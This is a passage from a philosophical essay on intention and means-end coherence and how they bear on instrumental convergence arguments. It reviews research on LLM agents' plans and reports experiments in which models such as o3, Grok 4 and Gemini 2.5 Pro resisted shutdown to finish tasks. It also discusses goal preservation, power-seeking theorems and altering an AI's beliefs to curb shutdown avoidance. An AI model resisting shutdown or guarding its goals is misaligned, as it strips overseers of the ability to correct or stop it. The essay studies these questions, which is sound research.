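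Another result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or the name may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case it might have intended to teach him after all. The added sentence was supposed to change only whether the user already knew how to make C-4, but it clearly changed more than that. Any change to a prompt also gives the model new evidence about the person writing it, whereas an experimenter can move a coin in a video game without changing anything else.

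Ward and colleagues admit that a very broad range of systems would pass the behavioural test. A thermostat would pass, because it stops heating if something else keeps the room warm. They also set aside intentions for the future and consider only a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. Their definition does not require a system to settle a question, resist reconsideration or know its own mind.

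The definition can't describe the traveller either. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision causes that outcome. The traveller believes that nothing he has decided will get him to New York, so on this definition he doesn't intend to go there. Finlay thinks that nobody can fail to intend the means to what he intends, and this definition comes close to guaranteeing that. It can help researchers find out what an AI system intends, but it can't show whether a missing means is a fault of belief or of will, because under it no means ever counts as missing.

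### Is a written plan an intention?

A language-model agent may write "I will check the logs and then fix the bug" before acting. A person who wrote this would be expressing an intention. The model's sentence might function as an intention too, if it helps cause the actions that follow. Or it might only describe a choice the model has made in some other way.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a model that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They interrupted its written reasoning at many points and made it choose a move each time. On average, its preferred move changed six times before settling, typically about halfway through the text. Where the text also announced a choice, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), so the announcement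 looks like a report of a choice the model had already made.

But the text also affects the choice. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different situation, it assigned a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and 13 to 17 per cent to the move it had made in its own situation. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, help to reconcile these findings. They located the point at which a model's answer to a mathematics problem settled, and altered a fifth of the numbers in its reasoning. The model kept its answer 61 per cent of the time when they altered the text before that point, and 95 per cent when they altered the text after it. The early text has a large effect on the answer, while the later text, which often includes phrases of doubt and rechecking, has little.

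A choice that stops changing halfway through resembles settling a question, but it may not be very stable. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second-choice move was correct. Even when the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95 per cent, the added sentence changed its choice 62.5 per cent of the time. This change isn't quite a failure to stick to a plan, because the sentence reads like the model's own conclusion, and a person who concluded that another route was correct would change course too.

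How long a written plan lasts depends partly on the software around the model. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, point out that the standard chat formats for two Qwen models delete the reasoning from earlier turns, so a plan that appears only in the reasoning is gone by the next turn. In their experiment, an agent had to move files without touching locked ones while a background program kept locking and unlocking them. Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked file in 22.8 per cent of its attempts when it didn't reason first, and in about 2 per cent when it did. Keeping the old reasoning made little further difference in short tasks but helped in longer ones, where the rate fell from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent.

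Old notes could also mislead the agent. In some cases, it had noted that a file was unlocked before an announcement implied that the file was now locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 such cases when it still had its notes and in 10 when it didn't. These notes record beliefs rather than intentions, but the result suggests that keeping text in view is not enough to produce the persistence Bratman describes, since a planner also has to notice when a change gives it reason to reconsider.

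### Do the agents keep to their plans?

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then carry out the task one step at a time with the plan in view. On tests of household tasks, web browsing and software repair, the agents completed the steps in the declared order in only 12 to 45 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the test. On another web test, they did so in 42 to 68 per cent. Agents followed longer plans less often; in the household tasks, they kept to between 37 and 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but to at most 21 per cent of those with six or seven.

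The standard is strict, because an agent that skips a needless step counts as departing from its plan. The automatic checker also agreed only moderately well with human judges, who agreed no better with one another. Sensible people also revise their plans. It is more telling that the plans helped so little. One model, DeepSeek-V4, completed 44 per cent of the household tasks without a plan and 48 per cent with one. When a separate program broke the task into subgoals and gave them to the model in order, the model completed 84 per cent. The program kept the end fixed and required the next step, as an intention is supposed to do. An agent of this kind has a stored plan, much as Rao and Georgeff's programs do, but part of the plan is outside the language model.

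### Knowing and doing

People sometimes work out what to do and then don't do it, and researchers have looked for a similar "knowing-doing gap" in language models. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma2 27B play a game in which it pressed buttons with unknown average payoffs. It had to write out a standard algorithm that favours little-tried buttons, calculate each button's score and press the one that scored highest. It identified the right button 87 per cent of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of them, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

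This looks like weakness of will, but the gap between judgment and action varies greatly between models. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-235B on tasks that require an outside tool, measuring how much more often each version judges correctly but acts wrongly than the reverse. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for the standard version and 2.0 for the version trained to reason first. Schmied and colleagues also narrowed the gap by training models further with rewards.

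What we count as knowing also matters. According to *STOCKTAKE* (2026), some measures don't distinguish agents that didn't know something from agents that knew it but didn't act on it, because they compare the agent with an ideal player who has information the agent lacks. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a simple classifier reading the internal states of Qwen 2.5 7B could distinguish dangerous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model's answers flagged only 45.1 per cent of the dangerous ones. The paper describes the model as knowing and failing to act. But if a belief is information that guides what a system does, then information that only an outside classifier uses is not yet a belief, and the gap may not be between belief and action.

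*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) shows more clearly where models go wrong. Wang asked models playing poker to state their chance of winning, the chance they would need to justify calling, a rule for deciding, and a decision. Their move differed from the stated decision in only 0.7 to 1.8 per cent of cases. When Wang instead used a simple program to guess the decision from the model's prose, the mismatch rate was 22 to 26 per cent, largely because the prose mentioned several possible moves and the program often picked the wrong one. But the decision often didn't follow from the rule. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its chance of winning as 42 per cent and the chance it needed as 16.7 per cent. Its rule was to raise if the difference was more than 5 points, but it called, explaining that its hand was too weak to justify raising.

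When Haiku misapplied its rule, it erred on the side of caution 99.5 per cent of the time, and an instruction to apply the rule mechanically halved the rate of such errors. Cognitivists would recognise the mistake in this hand as a violation of belief closure, because Haiku's stated beliefs included premises that imply "I should raise" and the conclusion that raising wasn't justified. Gemma2 instead identified the right button and then pressed another, which is closer to violating the enkratic requirement, and norms on belief don't explain that requirement.

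*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that in 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of cancer cases, models had the relevant knowledge but didn't commit to a decision. The model with the lowest rate often committed to the wrong treatment. Recommending a further consultation can also be the right decision for a doctor.

### Can they say what they intend?

Wang's models almost always did what they said they had decided to do. This resembles the way people know their intentions, but each model wrote its decision just before its move, and writing it may have helped cause the move. A person can also know what she will do because she has just decided to do it. The harder test is whether a model can correctly report an intention that it formed earlier and hasn't written down. Okcu and colleagues' interruptions show that the model could produce its eventual move well before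 announcing it, but they don't show that it could describe a choice it had already made.

A model's answers about its surroundings are an imperfect guide to its actions. In three of Okcu and colleagues' cases, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked, although it had chosen to move that way. They had asked the question separately, so the answer may not have been available to the model when it moved. When the model's preferred move changed, the accuracy of its answers about the grid rarely changed at the same time. Mouseli and Moayedi likewise found that a model's answer about a lock and its decision to move the file depended on different parts of the prompt. We can usually assume that a person's words and actions reflect the same beliefs, but that assumption needs checking for models. Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized models, and the rates may be quite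 different in the strongest ones.

### Which premises carry over?

The planning theory's premises apply almost unchanged to belief-desire-intention programs, whose designers borrowed them. Such a program has limited time, and its plans help it only if they are consistent and complete. The cognitivist's premises hold only if a designer builds them in, by making every intention come with a belief that it will succeed and by keeping the program's beliefs about its intentions accurate. The cognitivist derivation would then work, but a programmer who wanted to find means missing from the program's plans would still do better to check its list of intentions directly.

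For many policies trained by reward, neither set of premises applies. Belief closure requires separate beliefs that can fail to fit together, and the strong belief thesis requires an intention that the belief accompanies. A network that only turns situations into actions may have neither separate beliefs nor intentions. Only the weaker demand that applied to the squirrel remains, which is that anything pursuing a goal should take the steps needed to reach it. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin didn't violate even this demand, because it was pursuing something else.

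Of these ideas, belief closure applies most clearly to language-model agents, because they often write down their premises and conclusions, and anyone can check whether the conclusions follow. The strong belief thesis is much more doubtful. If declaring a plan involved believing one would carry it out as declared, most of Oota and colleagues' agents would have had false beliefs about themselves, and the experiments don't show that they had such beliefs. Wallace's and Brunero's derivations require the agent to notice that it lacks an intention, and accurate statements of decisions it has just made don't show that it can. The planning theory's premise about limited resources applies, since these agents work on long tasks and can keep only a limited amount of text in view. But the plan that has to be consistent and complete may belong to the whole agent, including the program that stores its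 task list, rather than to the language model alone.

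## Does instrumental convergence depend on which account is right?

The best-known forecasts about advanced AI assume very little about what such a system would ultimately want. Whatever it wants, the argument goes, it will probably also want to stay in operation, keep its goals and gather resources. In premises:

```
Usefulness:   Some means would help an agent to achieve most
              final goals.
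Recognition:  A capable agent will believe that they would help.
Pursuit:      An agent with a goal tends to take what it believes
              are good means to it.
Conclusion:   Capable agents with most final goals will tend to
              take these means.
```

Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the instrumental convergence argument in 2008. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he argued from microeconomic theory that any efficient goal-directed system would have certain further motives, whatever its main goal. Nobody has to program these in, because they follow from the assumption that the system pursues its goal rationally. For example, a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it makes no more progress once it stops working. Omohundro called these motives "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone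 counteracts them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, keeps the idea but speaks of instrumental reasons rather than drives, because "drive" suggests an urge that the system might struggle to resist. People don't have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing them helps with many other goals. An agent whose goal lies in the future has an instrumental reason to survive until then, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its goals, because it will do more to achieve them later if it still has them. Bostrom thinks almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He also supports Recognition directly, saying that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice their instrumental reasons.

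The dispute between cognitivists and their opponents bears only on Pursuit. Whether a second computer would help to count sand is a factual question, and whether a capable agent will believe that it would help is a matter of theoretical reasoning. Both sides accept the norms of belief. They disagree about what should lead an agent from a goal and a belief about means to an intention.

The claim that agents pursue instrumental goals can also be either a claim about what a rational agent must do or a prediction of what a system will do. The requirement and the prediction can differ, because a system can violate a requirement of rationality or meet it for some unrelated reason.

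### What coherence would demand of a sand-counter

Suppose a system intends to count the sand and believes that a second computer would halve the time, but it can finish without one. Like the traveller who could fly or take the bus, it can be means-end coherent on either account without intending to take the better means. So means-end coherence doesn't require it to gather useful resources. This comparison is an inference from the definitions, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom makes it.

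Staying in operation looks more like a necessary means. But a system that can copy itself, or leave the work to another program, may not believe that it has to survive. Bostrom himself notes that software agents might care less about preserving a particular copy than about preserving their goals. Even if the system believes that it will count the sand only if it now intends to prevent its shutdown, it can satisfy the wide-scope requirement by giving up its intention to count. So the requirement is too weak to support the argument for convergence, whichever account explains it.

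The accounts do have different implications for a system that noticed the problem. If Brunero is right about the norms of evidence, a cognitivist should hold that a sand-counter with no intention of preventing its shutdown ought to conclude that it won't finish, and so stop intending to finish. A practical account needn't favour dropping the intention. Ratoff's radical cognitivism would make convergence depend on the system's past behaviour. A system that had always let people switch it off could correctly predict that it would do so again, and its reasoning would contain no mistake.

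Some practical theories require more than means-end coherence does. Brunero's *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence* discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's theory, whose requirements also cover means that aren't necessary. This comes closer to Pursuit, but most goals have more useful means than anyone could take, so we also need to know which are worth taking.

### Useful means can cost too much

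Expected utility gives an answer. Suppose that finishing the count is worth 100 to the system, that its chance of finishing is 50 per cent with one computer and 80 per cent with two, and that getting the second costs it 10:

```
Carry on with one computer:    0.5 × 100        = 50
Get a second computer:         0.8 × 100 − 10   = 70
```

It should get the second computer, although it doesn't need one. If the cost were 40 instead of 10, the second line would come to 40 and it should continue with one computer. Cognitivists about means-end coherence and their opponents can both accept this calculation as a separate norm. The calculation uses probabilities and utilities, and doesn't require anything that counts as an intention.

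It does show that Usefulness is too weak a premise. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather keep the time it would take. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about robbing a bank. The money would be useful to him, but he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) observes that what serves one of an agent's goals needn't serve its goals as a whole.

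One might reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires, and the argument was meant to work without such assumptions. Convergence arguments also depend on what "help" means. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that they need an account of what it is to promote a goal, and examines whether making the goal more likely to be achieved is enough.

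So the argument needs more than Usefulness. It has to show that for most final goals, seeking resources or avoiding shutdown would be better than the alternatives once we include the downsides. Several researchers have tried to find out whether this is true by considering all possible goals at once.

### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved one set of results, which Thorstad explains and criticises. They consider programs that are rewarded for the states they reach, and ask what the best policy would be if the same rewards were assigned to different states.

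Here is a small example of the method. A program can either shut down or stay on. If it stays on, it can go to state A or state B and remain there. It cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to give the three end states rewards of 3, 2 and 1:

| Shut down | A | B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | stay on |
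| 1 | 3 | 2 | stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases because it can lead to two of the three end states. If it could lead to nine of ten end states, it would be best in nine out of ten cases.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, the best result the program can go on to get from there, averaged over possible rewards. In the example, this is 2 for shutting down and about 2.67 for staying on. Their general theorems show that if the futures open from one position include a copy of those open from another, with some states swapped, then at least as many ways of assigning the rewards give the first position more power as give the second more. Under some further conditions, moving to the position with more options is also at least as likely to be the best move as moving to the other.

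These theorems are about which policy scores highest. They would hold even if the program were just a table of situations and moves, with no beliefs or intentions, so they don't depend on the dispute about means-end coherence. To predict what an actual system will do, we would also have to assume that training produces something close to the best policy and that the system's goals are like a random draw from the goals the theorems cover.

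Thorstad challenges the assumption about goals. He imagines choosing whether to help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. If we shuffle the four values in every possible way, a crime comes out best in three-quarters of the cases. This doesn't show that he could easily have become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values by shuffling them, and training doesn't assign a system's goals that way either.

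He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the system counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland had ten states, it would make up ten of the example's twelve end states, and most ways of assigning rewards would favour going there. If counting states predicted behaviour, we could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. A capable system would more likely see that the ten states hardly differ and value them alike. But then we can infer little about how likely a system is to avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

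I think the Dreamland objection is the stronger of the two because it applies even if we know nothing about training. The number of states depends on how finely someone chooses to describe the world.

Thorstad adds that power in this sense means only being well placed to achieve one's goals. A system that wants to save the whales would seek it too. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the best policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but Thorstad doesn't think their theorems support this.

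### Random desires

Gallow uses decision theory to ask what "Sia", a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires, would do. He assumes that she is ideally rational and that we expect no outcome to satisfy her better than any other. On these assumptions, in a one-off decision between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. The example with six rows gives a different result because staying on there leads to a further choice between A and B. Gallow also lets Sia care about *how* she reaches an outcome. She might want to calculate digits of pi, and prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn people's atoms into computers.

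With three or more actions, or with choices that lead to further choices, some biases appear. One is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose action A has a certain outcome, while B and C could each lead to any of four equally likely outcomes. We don't know how much Sia would like any of these, but the average of four unknown values varies less than a single unknown value does:

```
Spread of our guess about an action ∝ √(sum of squared probabilities)

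A:         √(1²)          = 1
B and C:   √(4 × 0.25²)   = 0.5
```

A is therefore more likely than B or C to be her favourite, and also more likely to be her least favourite. If our guesses about her desires follow a normal distribution, she will choose A about 40 per cent of the time, and B and C about 30 per cent each.

She is also biased towards actions that leave her more choices later. Suppose someone offers her five different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She will take the first only if she likes it best, so she has a four in five chance of waiting.

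Finally, she tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can choose between *a* and *b* if she keeps them, and will certainly choose *a* if she changes them. Changing them is best only if she prefers "change and get *a*" to both "keep and get *a*" and "keep and get *b*". If each of these three is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two-thirds of the time.

Gallow argues that these biases fall well short of supporting Bostrom's conclusion, in *Superintelligence* (2014), that the default outcome of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe. If Sia improves her own mind, she may leave *more* to chance, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. An attack on humanity would also leave a lot to chance if its results depended on how people responded. And a bias towards further choices can lead her to risk death. Suppose she can either take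 a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible choices, so random desires make her more likely to play. Finally, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to do either, just as people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034 but aren't likely to pick either.

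Critics have objected that resources and survival are useful because they put an agent in a better position for later, and nothing in Gallow's one-off decisions would do this for Sia. His results about sequences of choices answer this objection only in part, since none of his examples gives her something like money that she could use for many purposes.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. He assumes that agents care only about final outcomes, and describes each option by the probabilities an agent could give those outcomes after choosing it. If one option offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends what the agent can bring about in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits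 this description, because a surviving agent could usually do nothing and get the outcome that would have followed its destruction.

Tarsney and Gallow mostly disagree about what to leave out of an agent's goals. If Sia can care about every detail of how she gets somewhere, then doing nothing while alive and being dead are different outcomes, and she might prefer either. Gallow is right that real agents face decisions of this kind, but most desires picked at random from his space would be very strange, since they would give separate weight to countless details. A system whose designers want it to count sand or answer emails may be closer to Tarsney's model.

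Even so, Tarsney warns that his results may not predict much. Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so neither option includes everything the other offers. He thinks the results are more predictive for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

Both analyses support a forecast about an ideally rational agent whose desires we know nothing about. They don't show that an agent with particular desires must seek power, or that engineers will build agents with random desires. Tarsney also assumes that an agent is certain its utilities won't change, which leaves aside whether it has to keep them.

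### Does a rational agent have to keep its goals?

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument that instrumental convergence depends on which account is right. An agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it can predict would alter that function.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the claim that rationality requires this. In one of its examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She turned down cake only after giving up the goal, so she never failed to take a means to a goal she had at the time.

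Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Ronya might have had a good reason to keep her goal, but a defender of convergence can't rely on such reasons, because the thesis covers agents with almost any final goal, including those that don't choose their goals for reasons. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but they deny that it is irrational to let the goal go.

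One critic replies by simplifying another of their examples. Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but decides not to press it. According to the critic, she is irrational when she makes that decision, because she still has the goal then and knows that pressing the button is a necessary means to it. The critic thinks it doesn't matter that she will have lost the goal by the time she fails to finish the wall.

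Southan and colleagues had anticipated an objection of this kind. They say it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal, but not when the missing means is the goal itself. In that case the agent never fails at a goal while it still has that goal.

That reason would excuse too much. Suppose a patient intends to finish a novel next year and believes he will do so only if he now intends to take his medicine, but he doesn't intend to take it. He will be dead and have no goals by the time the novel fails to appear, so he will never fail at a goal he still has. Yet he seems as incoherent today as the traveller without a ticket.

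This is because means-end coherence, by definition, concerns what a person intends and believes at a single time, and so can apply long before any failure. On the first day, Marian intends to paint the wall, believes that she will do so only if she now intends to press the button, and doesn't intend to press it. A cognitivist can say that her beliefs don't fit together, and Bratman can say that her plan has a gap. She could become coherent by giving up the wall then, which the wide-scope requirement permits. So Southan and colleagues seem to be right about someone who changes her mind, but not about someone who keeps a goal while knowingly letting herself lose it. This conclusion holds whichever account of the requirement is correct.

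An AI system might not be able to simply change its mind. If it can alter its goals only through an action, such as editing its own code, it has to decide on the edit while it still has the old goals, which puts it in Marian's position. If further training that it didn't choose shifts its goals, it hasn't made a decision that we could call irrational.

Tenenbaum's theory might be stricter about giving up goals. Haase objects that it seems to imply that abandoning *all* one's particular ends is instrumentally irrational. Even if we accepted that consequence, an agent could still exchange one goal for another.

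### Which goals does it use to judge the future?

Other critics say that the timing argument fits only a very short-sighted agent. Suppose that an agent makes ten paperclips today whatever it does, and can either keep its goal and make ten more tomorrow or switch its goal and make ten cakes. Whether it has anything to lose by switching depends on how it scores the two options:

| What the agent counts | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes |
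|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made today | 10 | 10 |
| Paperclips made on both days | 20 | 10 |
| Each day's success by that day's goal | 20 | 20 |

Only an agent that judges both days by its present goal will insist on keeping that goal. An agent that judges each day by that day's goal would do even better by adopting a goal that is extremely easy to satisfy. The critics say that people in AI who talk about goals usually mean the kind an agent uses to judge the whole future.

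Southan replies that the argument's conclusion is only that an agent wouldn't be instrumentally irrational just for abandoning its goal. The argument isn't about short-sighted agents, Southan says, and it isn't a prediction of what any agent will do. Southan also allows that there could be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to protect its goals.

Much of Bostrom's position is consistent with this. He says that an agent has *a reason* to prevent changes to its final goals, and he lists situations in which it might change them anyway. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it in a deal, or change its goals because others care what they are. It might also want to become more compassionate, or drop a goal that takes up too much memory and will probably never matter. In a neater example from Gallow, Sia wants only to push the left-hand button as often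 as possible. Pushing it makes her want only to push the right-hand one, and pushing that changes her back, so changing her goals is the best way to achieve them. Bostrom's forecast therefore requires only that agents usually act on the reason to keep their goals, and the timing argument doesn't show that they won't.

Some critics also doubt that an agent has a goal if it doesn't mind that a later change will defeat it. A man who cares about not killing people, for example, wouldn't take a pill that would make him enjoy killing them. Southan counts any end that an agent intends to bring about as a goal, and thinks that an alien intelligence might have ends without caring about them as people do. The critics suspect that AI systems will have goals that they try to protect from such changes, because humans do, current models seem to, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems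 that don't. They may well be right, but the requirements of rationality don't settle which systems engineers are likely to build, so the claim has to rest on evidence about those systems.

### From rational agents to trained ones

Bostrom wanted to make forecasts about systems, so he wrote about intelligence rather than rationality in any richer sense. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. A system can have this skill and still lack other things that some philosophers say full rationality requires.

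But an agent that can find good means may not tend to take them. One argument for connecting the two is that agents that don't maximise expected utility will sometimes accept sure losses, so training would tend to weed them out. Tarsney, who assumes expected-utility maximisation in his own model, is sceptical of this argument. If it fails, his results and Gallow's could hold for ideal agents but not for trained ones.

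Training can also give a system a goal that nobody intended. Thorstad describes a program that other researchers had trained to open chests with keys. It also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and when there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He accepts that such mistakes happen but doubts that they will produce goals that would lead a highly capable system to disempower humanity. He told the language model GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise what is wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence of how a model would act, since models' actions don't always match their answers.

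A trained system could also avoid shutdown without doing any means-end reasoning. If training rewarded it only for finishing its tasks, it might develop a habit of getting around interruptions, even if it had no beliefs about being switched off. Training could just as well give it a habit of stopping when asked. Omohundro allowed for this possibility when he said that the drives would be present unless someone counteracted them. The argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky assumes that, before a system is first deployed, it would be hard to be very confident that training had removed a default tendency to seek power. Tarsney sets out this premise without defending it, and says it is still unclear whether such tendencies will be hard to remove reliably.

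## Can an AI's instrumental subgoals be removed by changing only its beliefs?

Developers could try to stop a system from avoiding shutdown by changing its beliefs but not its goals. If it avoids shutdown only because it believes that doing so will help it count sand, changing its beliefs might be enough. They might target its belief that avoiding shutdown helps, its belief that it will reach its goal, or its beliefs about its own future actions.

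### Three beliefs to change

Suppose the sand-counter believes that it will finish only if it now intends to prevent its shutdown. Its developers then convince it that another program will finish the count if it stops. On every account, it is no longer required to intend the means, because revising the belief about the means is one of the ways the traveller could resolve the incoherence. An expected-utility calculation would also no longer favour accepting a loss to stay on. But means-end coherence only forbids an agent from lacking an intention it needs. If the system had already formed the intention to prevent its shutdown, it could keep that intention without violating the requirement, and on Bratman's theory intentions tend to persist until something prompts the agent to reconsider.

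The accounts disagree about the second belief. If the developers make the sand-counter doubt that it will finish, without convincing it that it won't, the strong belief thesis implies that it no longer intends to finish, so the demand no longer applies. The demand may still apply on the planning theory, as it does to the man who doubts that he can lift the log but still has to bend his knees. It still applies on the Very Weak Belief Thesis, because only certainty of failure would rule out the intention. Doubt could even strengthen the subgoal, because a system that learns that shutdowns often interrupt the count has a reason to avoid them, which it would lack if it were sure to finish anyway.

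The developers might instead convince the sand-counter that it won't try to prevent its shutdown. On Ratoff's radical cognitivism, this would be enough to remove the subgoal, since a system that predicts it won't resist doesn't intend to resist. If Brunero is right about the norms of evidence, other cognitivists should also say that the sand-counter ought to give up the count. On a practical account, it could still decide to resist.

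They could also convince the system, falsely, that it already intends to prevent its shutdown. It might then never form the intention, like the traveller who misremembers deciding to buy a ticket. Cognitivists and their opponents would disagree about whether the system was rational, but both could predict that the trick would work until the system checked its belief.

### How long would the change last?

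A system that learns from experience may correct a false belief that its developers have given it. Suppose an agent receives a payoff of 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if someone shuts it down first. The agent can always avoid shutdown, but doing so reduces its payoff by 0.05. People in fact shut it down in 30 per cent of runs, though its developers have made it 99 per cent sure that the rate is 1 per cent and 1 per cent sure that it is 30 per cent.

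```
Expected shutdown rate:   0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.30  =  0.0129
Expected loss per run:    0.0129 × 1                 =  0.0129
Cost of avoiding it:                                    0.05
```

So the agent doesn't bother to avoid shutdown. Then it reads the log of its first five runs, which shows three shutdowns. By Bayes' rule, it should multiply the odds that the rate is 30 per cent by how much better that rate explains the log:

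```
Probability of this log if the rate is 30%:   0.30³ × 0.70²  =  0.01323
Probability of this log if the rate is 1%:    0.01³ × 0.99²  =  0.00000098

New odds on 30%:   (1/99) × (0.01323 / 0.00000098)  ≈  136 to 1
```

The agent is now over 99 per cent sure that the rate is 30 per cent. It expects to lose about 0.30 per run by doing nothing, so it starts giving up 0.05 to avoid shutdown, although its goal has not changed. If it had checked after every run, a shutdown in the first run would have been enough to make it do this, because that alone raises the expected rate to about 8 per cent.

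The developers could prevent this by making the agent certain that the rate is 1 per cent, since it would then give every other rate a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. But an agent that can't learn how often people interrupt it will plan badly in other ways, for example by not saving its work.

Now suppose the agent starts out sure that the rate is 30 per cent when it is really 1 per cent. It gives up 0.05 per run to avoid an average loss of 0.01. If its developers show it accurate records, it will stop doing this, and later runs will usually confirm the lower rate. It might never have discovered the true rate on its own, because an agent that always avoids shutdown may not see how rarely anyone would have shut it down. The change of belief can last here because the new belief is true.

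### Does a clearer instruction change a belief or an end?

Experiments on language models rarely separate beliefs from goals this neatly. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a 2025 experiment by the AI safety organisation Palisade Research. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that this instruction took priority over every other reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent.

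Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they report in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They used a strict standard, on which the model complied only if it immediately asked for the next problem. They ran each version 1,000 times:

| Instructions and situation | Complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve them, but allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
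| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with shutdown only after finishing | 100% |

When Gemini didn't comply with the second version, it wrote that it had to finish the problems or at least keep its progress. It seems to have treated staying on as a means of finishing. The last row supports this, because Gemini allowed the shutdown once staying on would no longer help with the problems. There is little sign that it treated survival as an end in itself, though Rajamanoharan and Nanda think the test is too sensitive to wording to rule out a mild preference for survival. Gemini also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

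The clearer instructions may have changed either Gemini's beliefs or its ends. Perhaps Gemini always aimed to do what the user wanted, and the new wording corrected its false belief that the user cared most about the problems. Or perhaps the instruction to solve the problems made solving them an end in itself for Gemini, and the new wording gave it another end that took priority. Both explanations predict that Gemini will comply with the new wording. One could try to separate them by giving Gemini the same information without an instruction, such as in a note between two other people mentioning that the user doesn't care about the problems. If only Gemini's belief about the user matters, the note should work about as well as the instruction.

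A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence but cared more about explicit instructions, and that developers could patch one unwanted subgoal with an instruction but a more capable system would find others. One of the investigators replied that staying on to finish an assigned task is only a narrow kind of convergence, and that the test gives no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter answered that the general worry had only ever required the narrow kind. The commenter seems right about what the argument requires, since Gemini's apparent reason for staying on would apply to almost any unfinished task.

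### When survival no longer serves the goal

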